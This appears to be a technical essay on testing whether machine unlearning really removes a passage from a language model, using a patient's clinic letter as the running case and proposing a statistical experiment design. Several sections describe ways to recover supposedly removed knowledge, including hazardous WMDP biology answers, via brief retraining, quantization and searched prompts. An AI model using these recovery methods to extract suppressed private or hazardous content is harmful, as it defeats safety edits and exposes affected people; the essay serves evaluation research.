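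An experiment in the same paper shows why a step count can be hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues trained a model on an artificial language whose grammar has four levels, with six ways to expand each symbol at every level. They then fine-tuned it on text that used only three of the six. At various points in the fine-tuning, they switched back to training on the full grammar and counted the steps until the deleted rules made up 45% of those the model used, compared with 50% in the full grammar.

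After fairly short fine-tuning, the model relearned rules at the upper three levels much faster than a model with random weights did. This advantage shrank as fine-tuning continued, and by the last point only the top level still had it. Relearning began to slow while a linear probe could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly, well before the model lost its representations of them. During that period, fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable, and the model needed more steps to undo this. At the bottom level, where the rules concern pairs of neighbouring tokens and are very easy to learn, the fine-tuned model was slower than the random one at every point. These relearning results come from a single training run.

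Relearning therefore takes less time the more of the passage the model still holds, and more time the further the edit has pushed down the passage's probability. These effects can cancel out, so gradient ascent might leave half of the clinic letter in the weights and still produce a ratio of 1. To separate them, a tester could apply the same edit to some letters the model never saw, until they are as improbable as the clinic letter, and then train on those too. If the model still learns the clinic letter faster, the depth of the suppression can't be the reason.

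Luo and colleagues also found that the number of steps needed to suppress the deleted rules was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the number needed to lose the underlying representations was proportional to 1/η². With a learning rate ten times lower, suppression takes ten times as many steps and the deeper loss takes a hundred times as many. They attribute the deeper loss to random noise that builds up over many updates. When they added a strong enough pull toward the original weights, suppression happened as before but the representations survived. If this carries over to unlearning, edits may suppress a passage without removing it, since they are usually short and developers try to keep the rest of the model as it was.

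### Training on other parts of the forget set

Deeb and Roger avoid showing the model the answer. Their definition of removal is strict. Suppose the fact to remove is that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the year had been 1949 instead, the weights after a successful edit should be no different, apart from the randomness of training. In terms of mutual information, the condition is

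I(edited weights; answer) = 0

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so they test for it indirectly:

1. Choose facts that are independent, so that learning some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others.
2. Edit the model to forget all of them.
3. Retrain it on four fifths of the facts, 628 in their experiments.
4. Test it on the remaining 157.

If the edit taught the model a general habit of not answering such questions, retraining on some of the facts may break the habit for all of them. The score is

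recovery rate = accuracy of the edited model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

where both accuracies are for the facts left out of the retraining.

They edited Llama 3 8B with each of three methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on text to keep, and training on wrong answers. For facts the model had learned in its original training, such as the years of historical events, recovery rates were above 88% when the edit reduced the model's accuracy on the text to keep by no more than 5%. For invented birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning, the rate was still high for RMU but under 35% for the other two methods.

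These rates are hard to compare because guessing gets 25% of four-choice questions right. If the original model scores 80% and the edited one 70%, the recovery rate is 88%, but the edited model's margin over chance is only 82% of the original's. The correction matters more for low rates. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so if the original model knew nearly all of them, a rate of about 32% would be consistent with complete removal. The two methods with rates under 35% may therefore have removed most of what the fine-tuning added. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can make unlearning methods look more robust than they are, which is a reason to be cautious about results from TOFU.

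The researchers also checked that the test can find information they had hidden on purpose. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on invented birthdays, until the model gave 98% of the birthdays correctly. Then they froze those layers and edited only the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first half. The edit lowered accuracy to 35% on the birthdays it was meant to remove, while accuracy on other birthdays stayed at 82%. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays brought accuracy on the remaining hidden ones back to 83%.

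Some editing methods are meant to make a model resist retraining. Deeb and Roger tested one called RepNoise. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much information from the edited model as they got by fine-tuning the original. So if retraining at one learning rate fails to recover the passage, the learning rate may be the reason.

The design needs a forget set with many independent parts, which a single letter doesn't provide. Splitting the letter in two wouldn't help much, because a sentence about a seizure makes a later diagnosis of epilepsy easy to guess. But if the developer removed a hundred patients' letters in one edit, a tester could retrain the model on 80 and test it on the other 20. A negative result still wouldn't prove that the information was gone, because the edit might hide each letter in a different part of the model, and Deeb and Roger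 expect that their test could then miss it.

### Training on harmless text

A passage can also come back after training on text that contains none of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Hu and colleagues published in 2025. Hu's team made a model unlearn an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then fine-tuned it on character descriptions written by another language model. The descriptions gave only general facts, such as Harry's date of birth, but the edited model then reproduced the excerpt.

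One explanation is that text on the same topic revives the memory, but related text lost most of its advantage when the amount of training was equalized. In BLUR, a benchmark for this kind of relearning, closely related text brought back more than unrelated text. But the sets of text differed in size, and the model trained on each for one full pass, so it received more updates from the larger sets. Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same number of steps for every set and took the best result reached during training. On questions about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text brought back about as much as text about Harry Potter.

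They propose that the form of the sentences matters more than the topic, and tested this on TOFU. After making a model forget ten fictitious authors, they asked for the full name of the author born in a certain place on a certain date. An answer counted as recovered only if it contained the exact name. They retrained the edited model in one of two ways:

- On the other questions about the same ten authors. The average similarity to the target questions was 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on the number of character edits.
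- On full-name questions about different authors. The average similarity was 0.45.

With all three editing methods, retraining on full-name questions about different authors restored more of the missing names than retraining on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on questions about the same authors restored no names, even with many steps, while retraining on the full-name questions restored some within a few steps.

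The questions about the same authors contain the missing names. One asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the answer is Kuwait City. After retraining on the name and birthplace together, the model still couldn't name the author when given the birthplace. The full-name questions about other authors didn't contain his name. A model is very unlikely to guess such a name in full, so when it reappears after training on those questions, it was almost certainly still in the weights.

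Yoon and colleagues trace the effect to the stock phrases in TOFU's answers, such as "The full name of the author is". They measured the loss on these phrases and on the names separately, and found that the edit increasingly concentrated on the phrases. Training on similar questions makes the phrases probable again, and the name follows, as in the earlier example of a suffix whose first token is blocked while the rest remains nearly certain. When they reworded the questions in many ways before the edit, gradient ascent suppressed phrases and names about equally, and retraining no longer brought the names back after 50 steps of gradient ascent.

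TOFU is an extreme case because many of its questions and answers follow the same few templates, so form may matter less for ordinary prose. But a clinic's letters are often close to a template. A tester could train the edited model on letters about other patients and then give it the prefix of the letter in question. The other letters don't reveal this patient's diagnosis, but they show which illnesses the clinic treats, so a reference model would need the same training for comparison.

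Retraining on very little text may be enough to restore removed knowledge. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which the unlearning method RMU lowered a model's score on the biology questions in WMDP from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five samples from the retain set then raised the score to 62.4%.

### Did the test teach the answer?

Feng and colleagues raise the main objection to all these designs, which is that the test may put the information into the model instead of uncovering it. Their bit count for WMDP, mentioned earlier, compared about 1,430 bits of answers with the 1,500 bits that fit in a 100-token prompt found by computer search. The first figure is two bits for each four-option biology question the edited model answered correctly, nearly 55% of about 1,300. That overstates what the prompt had to supply, because guessing already gets 25% of the questions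 right. By a standard result in information theory, raising this to 55% takes only about 0.3 bits per question, or 380 bits in total.

The prompt has room for the answers, but that doesn't mean it contains them. The search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits, so it's hard to see how it could have encoded the answers to the other questions. More plausibly, the prompt changed how the model handles multiple-choice questions in general.

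To support their objection further, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to find a prompt for it. When they gave the same prompt to the ordinary version of the model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as a sign that a prompt can inject knowledge, although the prompt could also have been better at eliciting what the model already knew. In either case, nobody had made the ordinary model forget anything, so a similar gain in an edited model isn't evidence that the edit failed.

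Their evidence on retraining comes from Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, which had therefore never seen anything about TOFU's 200 authors. They created 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors, trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and tested it on held-out ones. Its accuracy on the held-out questions improved significantly.

They attribute the improvement to spurious correlations in TOFU, arguing that each question is about a different person. But there are ten questions per author, so unless they kept each author's questions together, some of the training questions would have been about authors in the test. The model may also have learned the format, or a pattern in the wording of the correct options. Whatever the reason, a model with nothing to remember got better at the test, so an edited model could also improve without remembering the removed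 text.

The apparent effect of retraining also depends on how answers are scored. On WMDP's biology questions, retraining restored the edited models' accuracy when Feng and colleagues took the most probable letter, A to D, as the answer. When they compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead, accuracy didn't recover in the same way, particularly for models edited with NPO. Retraining can therefore restore a model's ability to pick the right letter without making the right text more probable, so for a single passage, the tester should measure the probability of the suffix itself.

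The objection is much stronger for a single passage than for WMDP, because the tester has the whole answer. Suppose a model that never saw the clinic letter gives the 50 tokens of the suffix an average log-probability of −4, in natural-log units. The information it lacks is

50 × 4 / ln 2 ≈ 290 bits

The earlier figure of 750 bits was an upper limit for a suffix of arbitrary tokens. Real text takes fewer bits because the model can partly predict it. A search could fit 290 bits into a 20-token prompt, and training on the letter supplies all 290 in every pass. The letter's return after such training is therefore no evidence of whether it had been removed. The speed of its return can be evidence, but only when compared with reference models or matched controls.

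Training on other text avoids most of this problem, but the tester still has to show how much that text gives away. Feng and colleagues recommend stating an *injection budget*, a limit on the amount of information that the test may add, though they describe their own ways of measuring it as relatively heuristic. For a single passage, a reference model offers a more direct measure:

bits missing = −log₂ P(suffix | prefix)

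Suppose the total surprisal of a passage about one patient starts at 290 bits for both the edited model and a reference model that has no information about that patient. The tester trains both on letters about other patients, and the surprisal falls to 270 bits for the reference model and 40 for the edited one. Learning from those letters alone would account for about 20 bits of the edited model's 250-bit drop. The remaining 230 bits must come from information about the patient that the edited model still held.

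The tester should compare the two models' figures after the training, not how much each improved. If over-unlearning had raised the edited model's figure to 600 bits before the training, a fall to 270 would be an improvement of 330 bits, but the edited model would still be no closer to reciting the letter than a model that had never seen it.

### When the edit has damaged the model

If retraining doesn't bring the letter back, the edited model may have lost most of its abilities. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) edited Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP with 12 methods. They compared each edited model with the original by measuring how sensitive the loss was to each weight, on the text to forget and on general text. They then retrained 11 of the models on 50 documents from the forget set and measured how much accuracy each regained on the WMDP questions.

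| Change caused by the edit | Number of models | Accuracy regained, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none on the text to forget | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Large on the text to forget, small on general text | 5, including RMU, NPO and SimNPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Large on general text | 3, including gradient ascent | 0.0 to 1.2 |

A tester who checked only whether knowledge returned would pass the models in the top and bottom rows. The edits in the top row had barely lowered accuracy, so there was little to regain. Those in the bottom row had reduced accuracy on WMDP to about the level of guessing, but had also badly damaged performance on other subjects, and the retraining was too brief to repair these models.

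The model edited with RMU regained 27 points of accuracy. Based on the paper's other figures, the edit seems to have lowered its accuracy by 27 to 30 points, so the model recovered nearly all of what it lost. No model without the hazardous knowledge went through the same retraining, so some of the gain may be new learning from the 50 documents.

If the clinic letter doesn't return after brief retraining, the tester should not treat that as a sign of removal before checking that the edited model can still learn an unseen letter at a normal speed. If the model can't, the test doesn't show whether the clinic letter was removed.

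Damage can also make a model appear to remember more than it does. As with the trained probes on MUSE, retraining may raise a word-overlap score just by restoring the model's ability to write ordinary prose. This could explain part of the recovery that Yoon and colleagues found after training on placeholder text, because they measured it by ROUGE-L overlap with the original model's answers. Their later experiment avoids this problem by counting only exact names.

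### Rounding the weights

*Quantization* can undo an edit without any training text. It rounds each weight to the nearest point on a coarse grid so that it can be stored in fewer bits, usually to make the model smaller and faster. Rupa and Andy, as do Ataee and Triantafillou, cite a 2025 paper by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, as evidence that quantization can bring back supposedly unlearned knowledge.

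With a spacing of Δ between grid points, a weight w becomes

rounded weight = Δ × round(w / Δ)

Suppose Δ is 0.01 and the edit moved a weight from 0.123 to 0.121. Both values round to 0.12, so rounding erases the edit to that weight. If the edit moved a weight by a distance d smaller than Δ, the two versions round to different values with a probability of about d/Δ. When d is a tenth of Δ, about 90% of the weights end up at the same value as in a quantized copy of the original model. The other 10% move by a full Δ, ten times as far as the edit moved them. Because rounding erases the edit to some weights and enlarges it in others, the only way to find out whether the letter returns is to quantize the edited model and test it.

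If all 50 tokens of the suffix return after rounding, the letter must have been in the edited weights, because rounding adds no information about the patient. This is also a practical failure, since many people run quantized copies of open models and could see the letter without trying to recover it. The return of a single word, such as the drug's name, is weaker evidence because rounding can change a model's guesses even when they have nothing to do with the letter. The tester should check whether a quantized reference model also produces the word.

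If the letter doesn't return, the edit may just have moved the weights too far for rounding to undo it. A higher learning rate could move them that far without removing any more of the letter.

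## What current evaluations leave out, and a design for one passage

Different tests of the same edited model often lead to different conclusions. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh and colleagues ran several tests on models that were supposed to forget the BBC articles in MUSE. Scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the model revealed more. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. SAM is a version of NPO meant to withstand relearning, and PARS is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method.

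| Model | Continuing the articles | Questions, one answer | Questions, best of 64 answers | Continuing the articles after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 56.3 | 63.7 | 96.4 | not run |
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 53.4 | 93.2 | 73.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.3 | 90.9 | 41.5 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 47.1 | 92.0 | 78.9 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 41.3 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 40.1 | 80.6 | 26.8 |

NPO removed the articles completely according to the first column, but removed almost nothing according to the third. Both results can be true because the columns measure different things on different scales.

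The first and last columns measure how much the wording of the model's continuation overlaps with the real one. The middle two measure content, using questions with short keyword answers. The score is the share of those keywords that appear in the model's answer, so it doesn't penalize long, rambling answers. The third column also keeps only the most revealing of 64 randomly sampled answers, which raises the score even for a model that is guessing. For example, the retrained model named the right bus route without having seen the article.

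Each column therefore needs its own baseline from a retrained model. Compared with the retrained model that Lee and colleagues tested, NPO's 0.3 is about 20 points too low and its 41.3 is 8 points too high. The table has no baseline for the other two columns, so readers can't tell from it whether 90.9 is a bad result.

Scores in the relearning column can also reflect new learning, because each model was trained for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set and then tested on the forget set, which can include articles it had just seen. GradDiff and SimNPO ended up well above the 56.3 that the model scored before unlearning. They can't have recovered more than the model originally had, so they must have learned some of the text during those 75 steps.

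Even the same test on the same method can give different results. For GradDiff, *Leak@k* reports 82 for the best of 64 answers, 11 points lower than in the table. In the same paper, repeating the sampling 25 times for one model on TOFU gave a standard deviation below 0.7 points, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the gap. The two studies probably ran the edit differently.

### What the benchmarks test instead of one passage

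All the scores in the table are averages, but the patient wants to know about one letter. An average can stay the same while the results for individual texts change a great deal. On TOFU, one edited model answered 19% of 400 questions correctly under greedy decoding, and 20.5% of its answers were correct under random sampling. On the questions it had got wrong under greedy decoding, 10.7% of the sampled answers were correct, and on those it had got right, only 62.4% were, so the two changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

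Researchers have largely solved this problem in membership inference, where the conformal test and the scale that Wang and colleagues propose both give a result for a single example. But the benchmarks still report averages.

Another limitation is that some benchmarks add the text to the model by fine-tuning. MUSE needed a model that had never seen the forget set, so it used Llama 2, which came out before the news articles, and fine-tuned it on those articles. For the other half of the benchmark, it used a model whose original training data did not include the Harry Potter books. This made it practical to have a reference model, but it also means that the model learned the text last and in a short time. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such text is easier to remove than text from the original training. Lizzo and Heck name the use of fine-tuning as a limitation of their own work with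 TOFU, because a model may represent personal information from its original training differently.

Using their evaluation framework, TRIAGE, Ataee and Triantafillou found a related sign of this on TOFU and MUSE-News, where most edits barely changed how sensitive the loss was to each weight. They suggest that removing what a short fine-tuning added may legitimately require little change. But an edit that did nothing would look the same, so the measure can't distinguish success from failure on these benchmarks. The Hubble models avoid this problem because their planted text was in the original training data.

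Benchmarks such as MUSE also supply a complete forget set. But a developer who receives a complaint about the clinic letter has to find the copies first, and a missed copy can undo the edit. MUSE's news forget set contains 800,000 tokens, about 8,000 times as many as the letter. The other sizes Lee and colleagues tested were all larger, up to 3.3 million tokens.

A tester who knows how the developer made the edit has a further advantage. Feng and colleagues edited one model on multiple-choice questions about biology and another on running text, then retrained both in each format. Relearning generally took fewer examples when the format matched the one used in the edit. An outsider who doesn't know the format could therefore conclude that a passage is gone, even though the developer would have recovered it with the same number of examples.

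### Whether a test would have noticed

Laboratories check their tests with *positive controls*, samples known to contain what the test should detect. Benchmarks include one such control when they score the unedited model, but this is a weak check because a model that recites a text in full is the easiest case to detect.

One test in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* seems to do badly even on this case. The paper searched for a string of tokens that would make a model reveal the MUSE articles, then added it to prompts not used in the search. The edited models scored between 9 and 17, which the paper presents as a measure of their robustness. But the unedited model scored only 17.5 with the string, compared with 56.3 and 63.7 with plain prompts. Although the two sets of scores may measure overlap differently, a test that gets so little from a model known to contain the articles is poor evidence that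 another model lacks them.

A better positive control is a faint or deliberately hidden trace, such as the birthdays that Deeb and Roger confined to the first half of a model's layers. TRIAGE includes tests for the opposite error, which is to report a change where there is none. Ataee and Triantafillou say they can't validate where TRIAGE locates a change, because nobody knows where a model holds a piece of knowledge.

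Their results also show why a raw measurement needs a comparison. One of their measures estimates how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Two edits that had almost no effect on anything else changed this measure by 22% to 27%, so a 25% change after a new edit would mean very little on its own.

Running more tests makes it more likely that at least one finds the passage, but also that at least one raises a false alarm. With 20 independent tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Running many tests also allows a tester to report only the convenient results. Feng and colleagues searched for short strings that made models answer hazardous questions correctly, and scored the answers in three formats. In one format, the search succeeded much less often on models edited with RMU or NPO than on the unedited model. When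 the models had to write out the answer, the search tended to succeed more often on the NPO models than on the unedited model. Feng and colleagues recommend publishing the results for every format. A tester who does this should also state one false-alarm rate for the whole set of tests.

Benchmarks do check whether the edited model still works. MUSE includes questions about the articles the model should retain, and TOFU combines nine measures of usefulness. But they report these results separately from forgetting, so a broken model can still get an excellent score for forgetting. Lee and colleagues write that only one of the eight methods they tested avoids severe privacy leakage. On the news articles, gradient ascent had the least leakage, at 5.2%, but it also left the model unable to answer questions about any articles.

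### Measuring damage next to the target

TRIAGE goes furthest in repairing this last problem. It divides the test material into three groups: what the model should forget, related material that it should keep, and general text. For WMDP, the related material covers subjects such as virology and computer security. Ataee and Triantafillou then measure two things for each group. One is the relative drop in accuracy:

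drop = 100 × (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The other is a change inside the model. For each weight w_i, they calculate how strongly the loss on a group of texts responds to that weight,

F_i = average of (∂loss / ∂w_i)²

and compare the list of all these values before and after the edit:

change = 100 × ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖

The table shows some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to make one answer more likely than another.

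| Method | Internal change, to forget | Internal change, related | Accuracy drop, to forget | Accuracy drop, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.05 | 6.04 | 48.4 | 27.9 |
| NPO | 6.06 | 12.24 | 29.4 | 16.4 |
| DPO | 7.60 | 17.82 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17 | 6.86 | 55.1 | 57.4 |

NPO and DPO look selective when judged by accuracy, because they lowered accuracy more on questions about the hazardous knowledge than on questions about related subjects. But internally, they changed the model's response to related text about twice as much as its response to hazardous text. Across 12 methods, the two measures of selectivity were essentially uncorrelated (r = −0.13). Ataee and Triantafillou leave open whether the internal measure detects harmless changes or the questions miss real damage.

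For DPO, their fluency check suggests that the multiple-choice questions missed real damage. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it rises as the model assigns a text lower probability. After the DPO edit, perplexity on the related text was about 10²⁸ times as high as before. The model could still pick the right letter in most of the related multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly before, but it could no longer predict ordinary prose on these subjects. Its perplexity on general Wikipedia text was unchanged, so testing only general text would not have revealed the damage.

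TRIAGE's labels are less certain than its measurements. It classes RMU's edit as partly localized because 7.05 is larger than 6.04, but the 95% intervals (±0.32 and ±1.19) overlap. However, the order stayed the same when the researchers used fewer samples or measured other groups of weights. TRIAGE also states that a large internal change doesn't prove removal.

Their criteria for choosing related material also work well for single passages. The material must not depend on the information to be removed, and the original model must do well enough on it that its performance could drop. For the clinic letter, the clinic's address and opening hours would qualify, as would letters about other patients. A question about which activities this patient should avoid would not qualify, because a good answer depends on the diagnosis.

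### One experiment for the clinic letter

A tester could combine these repairs in one experiment. Most of its parts are established, but the combination is only a proposal. The tester would need the original model and the ability to repeat the developer's edit.

1. **Fix the rules.** Before seeing any results, write down what the edit is supposed to achieve, the prompts, the number of samples, the score and cut-off for each test, and the total false-alarm rate. The person making the edit shouldn't see the prompts.
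2. **Write comparable letters.** Use the clinic's template with invented patients. Draw each diagnosis and drug at random from a fixed list, and assign the letters to groups at random.
3. **Plant some of them.** Train a copy of the original model on the planted groups until it gives most of their suffixes about the same probability as it gave the real one before the edit.
4. **Apply the edit.** Make 300 copies of the planted model and edit a different letter out of each.
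5. **Check that the copies work.** Measure perplexity on related and general text, and make sure that each copy can still learn an unseen letter at a normal speed.
6. **Run the tests.** Begin with those that only read the model's output and end with those that change its weights. Then run the same tests on the real edited model and the real letter.
7. **Compare with reference models.** Repeat the extra training ten times without the 300 edited letters.

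The groups have different purposes:

| Group | Letters | In the extra training? | Treatment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 300 | Yes | The developer's edit, one letter per copy | How often the edit leaves a detectable trace |
| Unedited | 100 | Yes, half of them with few repetitions | None | Whether the tests find strong and faint traces |
| Suppressed on purpose | 100 | Yes | An edit that blocks only the suffix's first token | Whether the tests can see through suppression |
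| Never trained on | 10,200 | No | None | How often the tests raise false alarms |

The tester should look for the unedited letters in both the planted model and the edited copies. If a test detects them in the planted model but not in the edited copies, the edit has suppressed clinic letters in general, so the test can no longer show anything specific about the letter the developer wanted to remove.

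Removing one letter from each copy of the model takes longer than removing all 300 in a single edit, but it is closer to the real request and keeps the results nearly independent. The time required also seems manageable. Ataee and Triantafillou took 10 to 15 minutes per edit on a machine with three graphics processors. At that rate, 300 edits would take 50 to 75 hours, and removing a single letter should need fewer steps than their edits did.

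The order of the tests follows a proposal by Lizzo and Heck, which has three levels of evaluation. The lowest uses the original examples, the next uses other ways of asking for the same information, such as translations, and the highest uses deliberate attacks, including relearning. For the letter, the tester would start with completion and questions, then examine token probabilities and hidden states, and leave rounding and retraining for last. Each test that changes the weights needs a fresh copy of the model, because otherwise a later test could find what an earlier one taught it. If an early test finds the real letter and passes its controls, the tester can stop, because the edit has failed. If it finds nothing, the tester goes on to the next test.

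### How many letters are enough

Suppose the tests find no trace in any of the 300 edited letters. If they would detect a trace in a share p of such letters, the chance of no detections in n independent letters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger n, this is close to 3/n, a shortcut that statisticians call the *rule of three*.

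| Letters tested, none detected | Upper bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the tests detect no trace of any of the 300 letters, the tester can say that they would detect one after fewer than about 1% of such edits. One detection among the 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6%. A single letter allows no useful bound, because tests that detect a trace after 95% of edits would still miss one time in 20. Testing the same letter in 300 ways doesn't help, since the results all depend on the same edit.

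The bound applies only to traces that the tests can detect, so its value depends on how many of the positive controls they find. If the tests find all 100 letters suppressed on purpose, they detect at least 97% of such cases, again at 95% confidence. If they find only half of the letters planted with few repetitions, up to about 2% of the edited letters could have left a trace that faint, and somewhat more after allowing for uncertainty in that detection rate.

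False alarms have to be very rare for this to work. At a total false-alarm rate of 5%, a perfect edit would produce about 15 detections in 300 letters, and the chance of no detections would be about one in five million. At 0.1%, that chance is 74%. The tester could divide that 0.1% among the five tests by allowing 0.06% for relearning and 0.01% for each of the other four.

These rates determine how many unseen letters the experiment needs. The smallest p-value from N controls is 1/(N + 1), so a cut-off of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 letters and one of 0.06% requires at least 1,666. The tester can reach these totals by pooling letters across the 300 copies, which is reasonable because the letters come from the same random process and all the copies went through the same kind of edit. Scoring 34 different unseen letters in each copy gives 10,200, and using six of each 34 for relearning gives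 1,800.

The real letter can't meet such strict cut-offs. With 99 later letters from the clinic as controls, its smallest possible p-value is 1% per test, or 5% after multiplying by five to correct for the number of tests. The evidence for the real letter is therefore a weaker test, plus the success rate of the same edit on similar planted letters. That rate applies to the real letter only if the edit works equally well on a letter from the original training data, which tests on planted letters can't establish.

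### Showing that two models are alike

Failing to find a difference between the edited model and one that never saw the letter doesn't show that the two match. TOFU nevertheless passes an edit when the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is above 0.1. The test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two models' scores. A high p-value can mean that the models are alike or that there were too few questions to tell them apart. With 400 questions per model, the edit passes if the gap is below about 9 percentage points, but with the 40 questions in TOFU's smallest forget set, it can pass with a gap of up to about 27 points.

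An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The tester first states a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then has to show that the real difference is smaller. MUSE sets such a margin, accepting privacy leakage within 5% of the retrained model's value, but applies it to a single figure without a confidence interval.

For the clinic letter, a suitable quantity is the information that the edited model still has about the drug, compared with the reference models:

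d = log₂ P_edited(drug) − log₂ P_reference(drug)

Here P_reference is the median over the ten reference models. A value of 1 bit means the edited model gives the right drug twice the probability that a model without the letter would give it. If the tester decides that anything less is harmless, the margin runs from −1 to +1. The edit passes if the 90% confidence interval for the average d lies entirely inside the margin. This is equivalent to a one-sided test at 5% for each end.

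Suppose the average d is 0.3 bits and the standard deviation is 2. The verdict then depends on the number of letters:

| Letters | 90% interval for the average | Equivalence test | Ordinary test for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.86 to 1.46 | Not shown | p ≈ 0.65 |
| 300 | 0.11 to 0.49 | Shown | p ≈ 0.01 |

The edit would pass a rule like TOFU's with 10 letters and fail it with 300, though the difference is the same and too small to matter. A good edit passes the equivalence test more easily when there is more evidence. The test also detects over-unlearning, because an edit that makes the drug far too improbable pushes d below −1.

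This is still an average, so it can't replace the search for individual traces. If the edit failed completely on one letter, the model might give the right drug a probability of 0.9 where a reference model gives 0.02. For that letter, d would be 5.5 bits, but the average over 300 letters would rise by only 0.02 bits.

The parts of the design differ in how well established they are:

| Part of the design | Standing |
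|---|---|
| Planted sentences, reference models, relearning | Established in research on memorization and unlearning |
| Cut-offs from unseen text, fixed in advance | Established for showing memorization, less so for showing removal |
| Checks on related and general text | Established, most fully in TRIAGE |
| Rule of three, allowance for many tests, equivalence test | Standard statistics, but not part of MUSE's scores or TOFU's pass mark |
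| One edit per copy, letters suppressed on purpose, pooled controls | Proposal |
| All of these in one experiment | Proposal |

### What each kind of access allows

Few people can run the whole experiment. Each row of the next table adds to the access in the rows before it.

| Access | What the tester can run | What they still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Text output only | Completion, questions, rewordings, translations, repeated sampling | Detect a suffix that is too improbable to sample |
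| Token probabilities | Generation probability, search for blocked tokens, conformal test | Find information that doesn't affect the output |
| Weights of the edited model | Hidden states, rounding, relearning | Measure what the edit changed |
| Weights of the original model and the editing method | Comparison before and after, planted letters, trial edits | Confirm that the controls were not in the training data |
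| Training data and enough computing power to retrain | Search for copies, reference models for the real letter | Rule out a trace that none of the tests can detect |

The second row requires the probability of any token the tester chooses. An interface that returns only the few most probable tokens at each step isn't enough, because a suppressed token may not be among them.

The patient is usually in the first row, with a chat window and a copy of the letter. This may be enough to show that an edit failed, for example if the model names the right drug far more often for her than for invented patients with similar letters. But if she finds no sign of the letter, she has learned very little about whether it was removed. The developer has the access in the last row, though retraining is expensive, and can run every test up to the planted letters without retraining. An outside examiner with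 both sets of weights and the editing method could run the same tests, using letters written after the model's release as controls.
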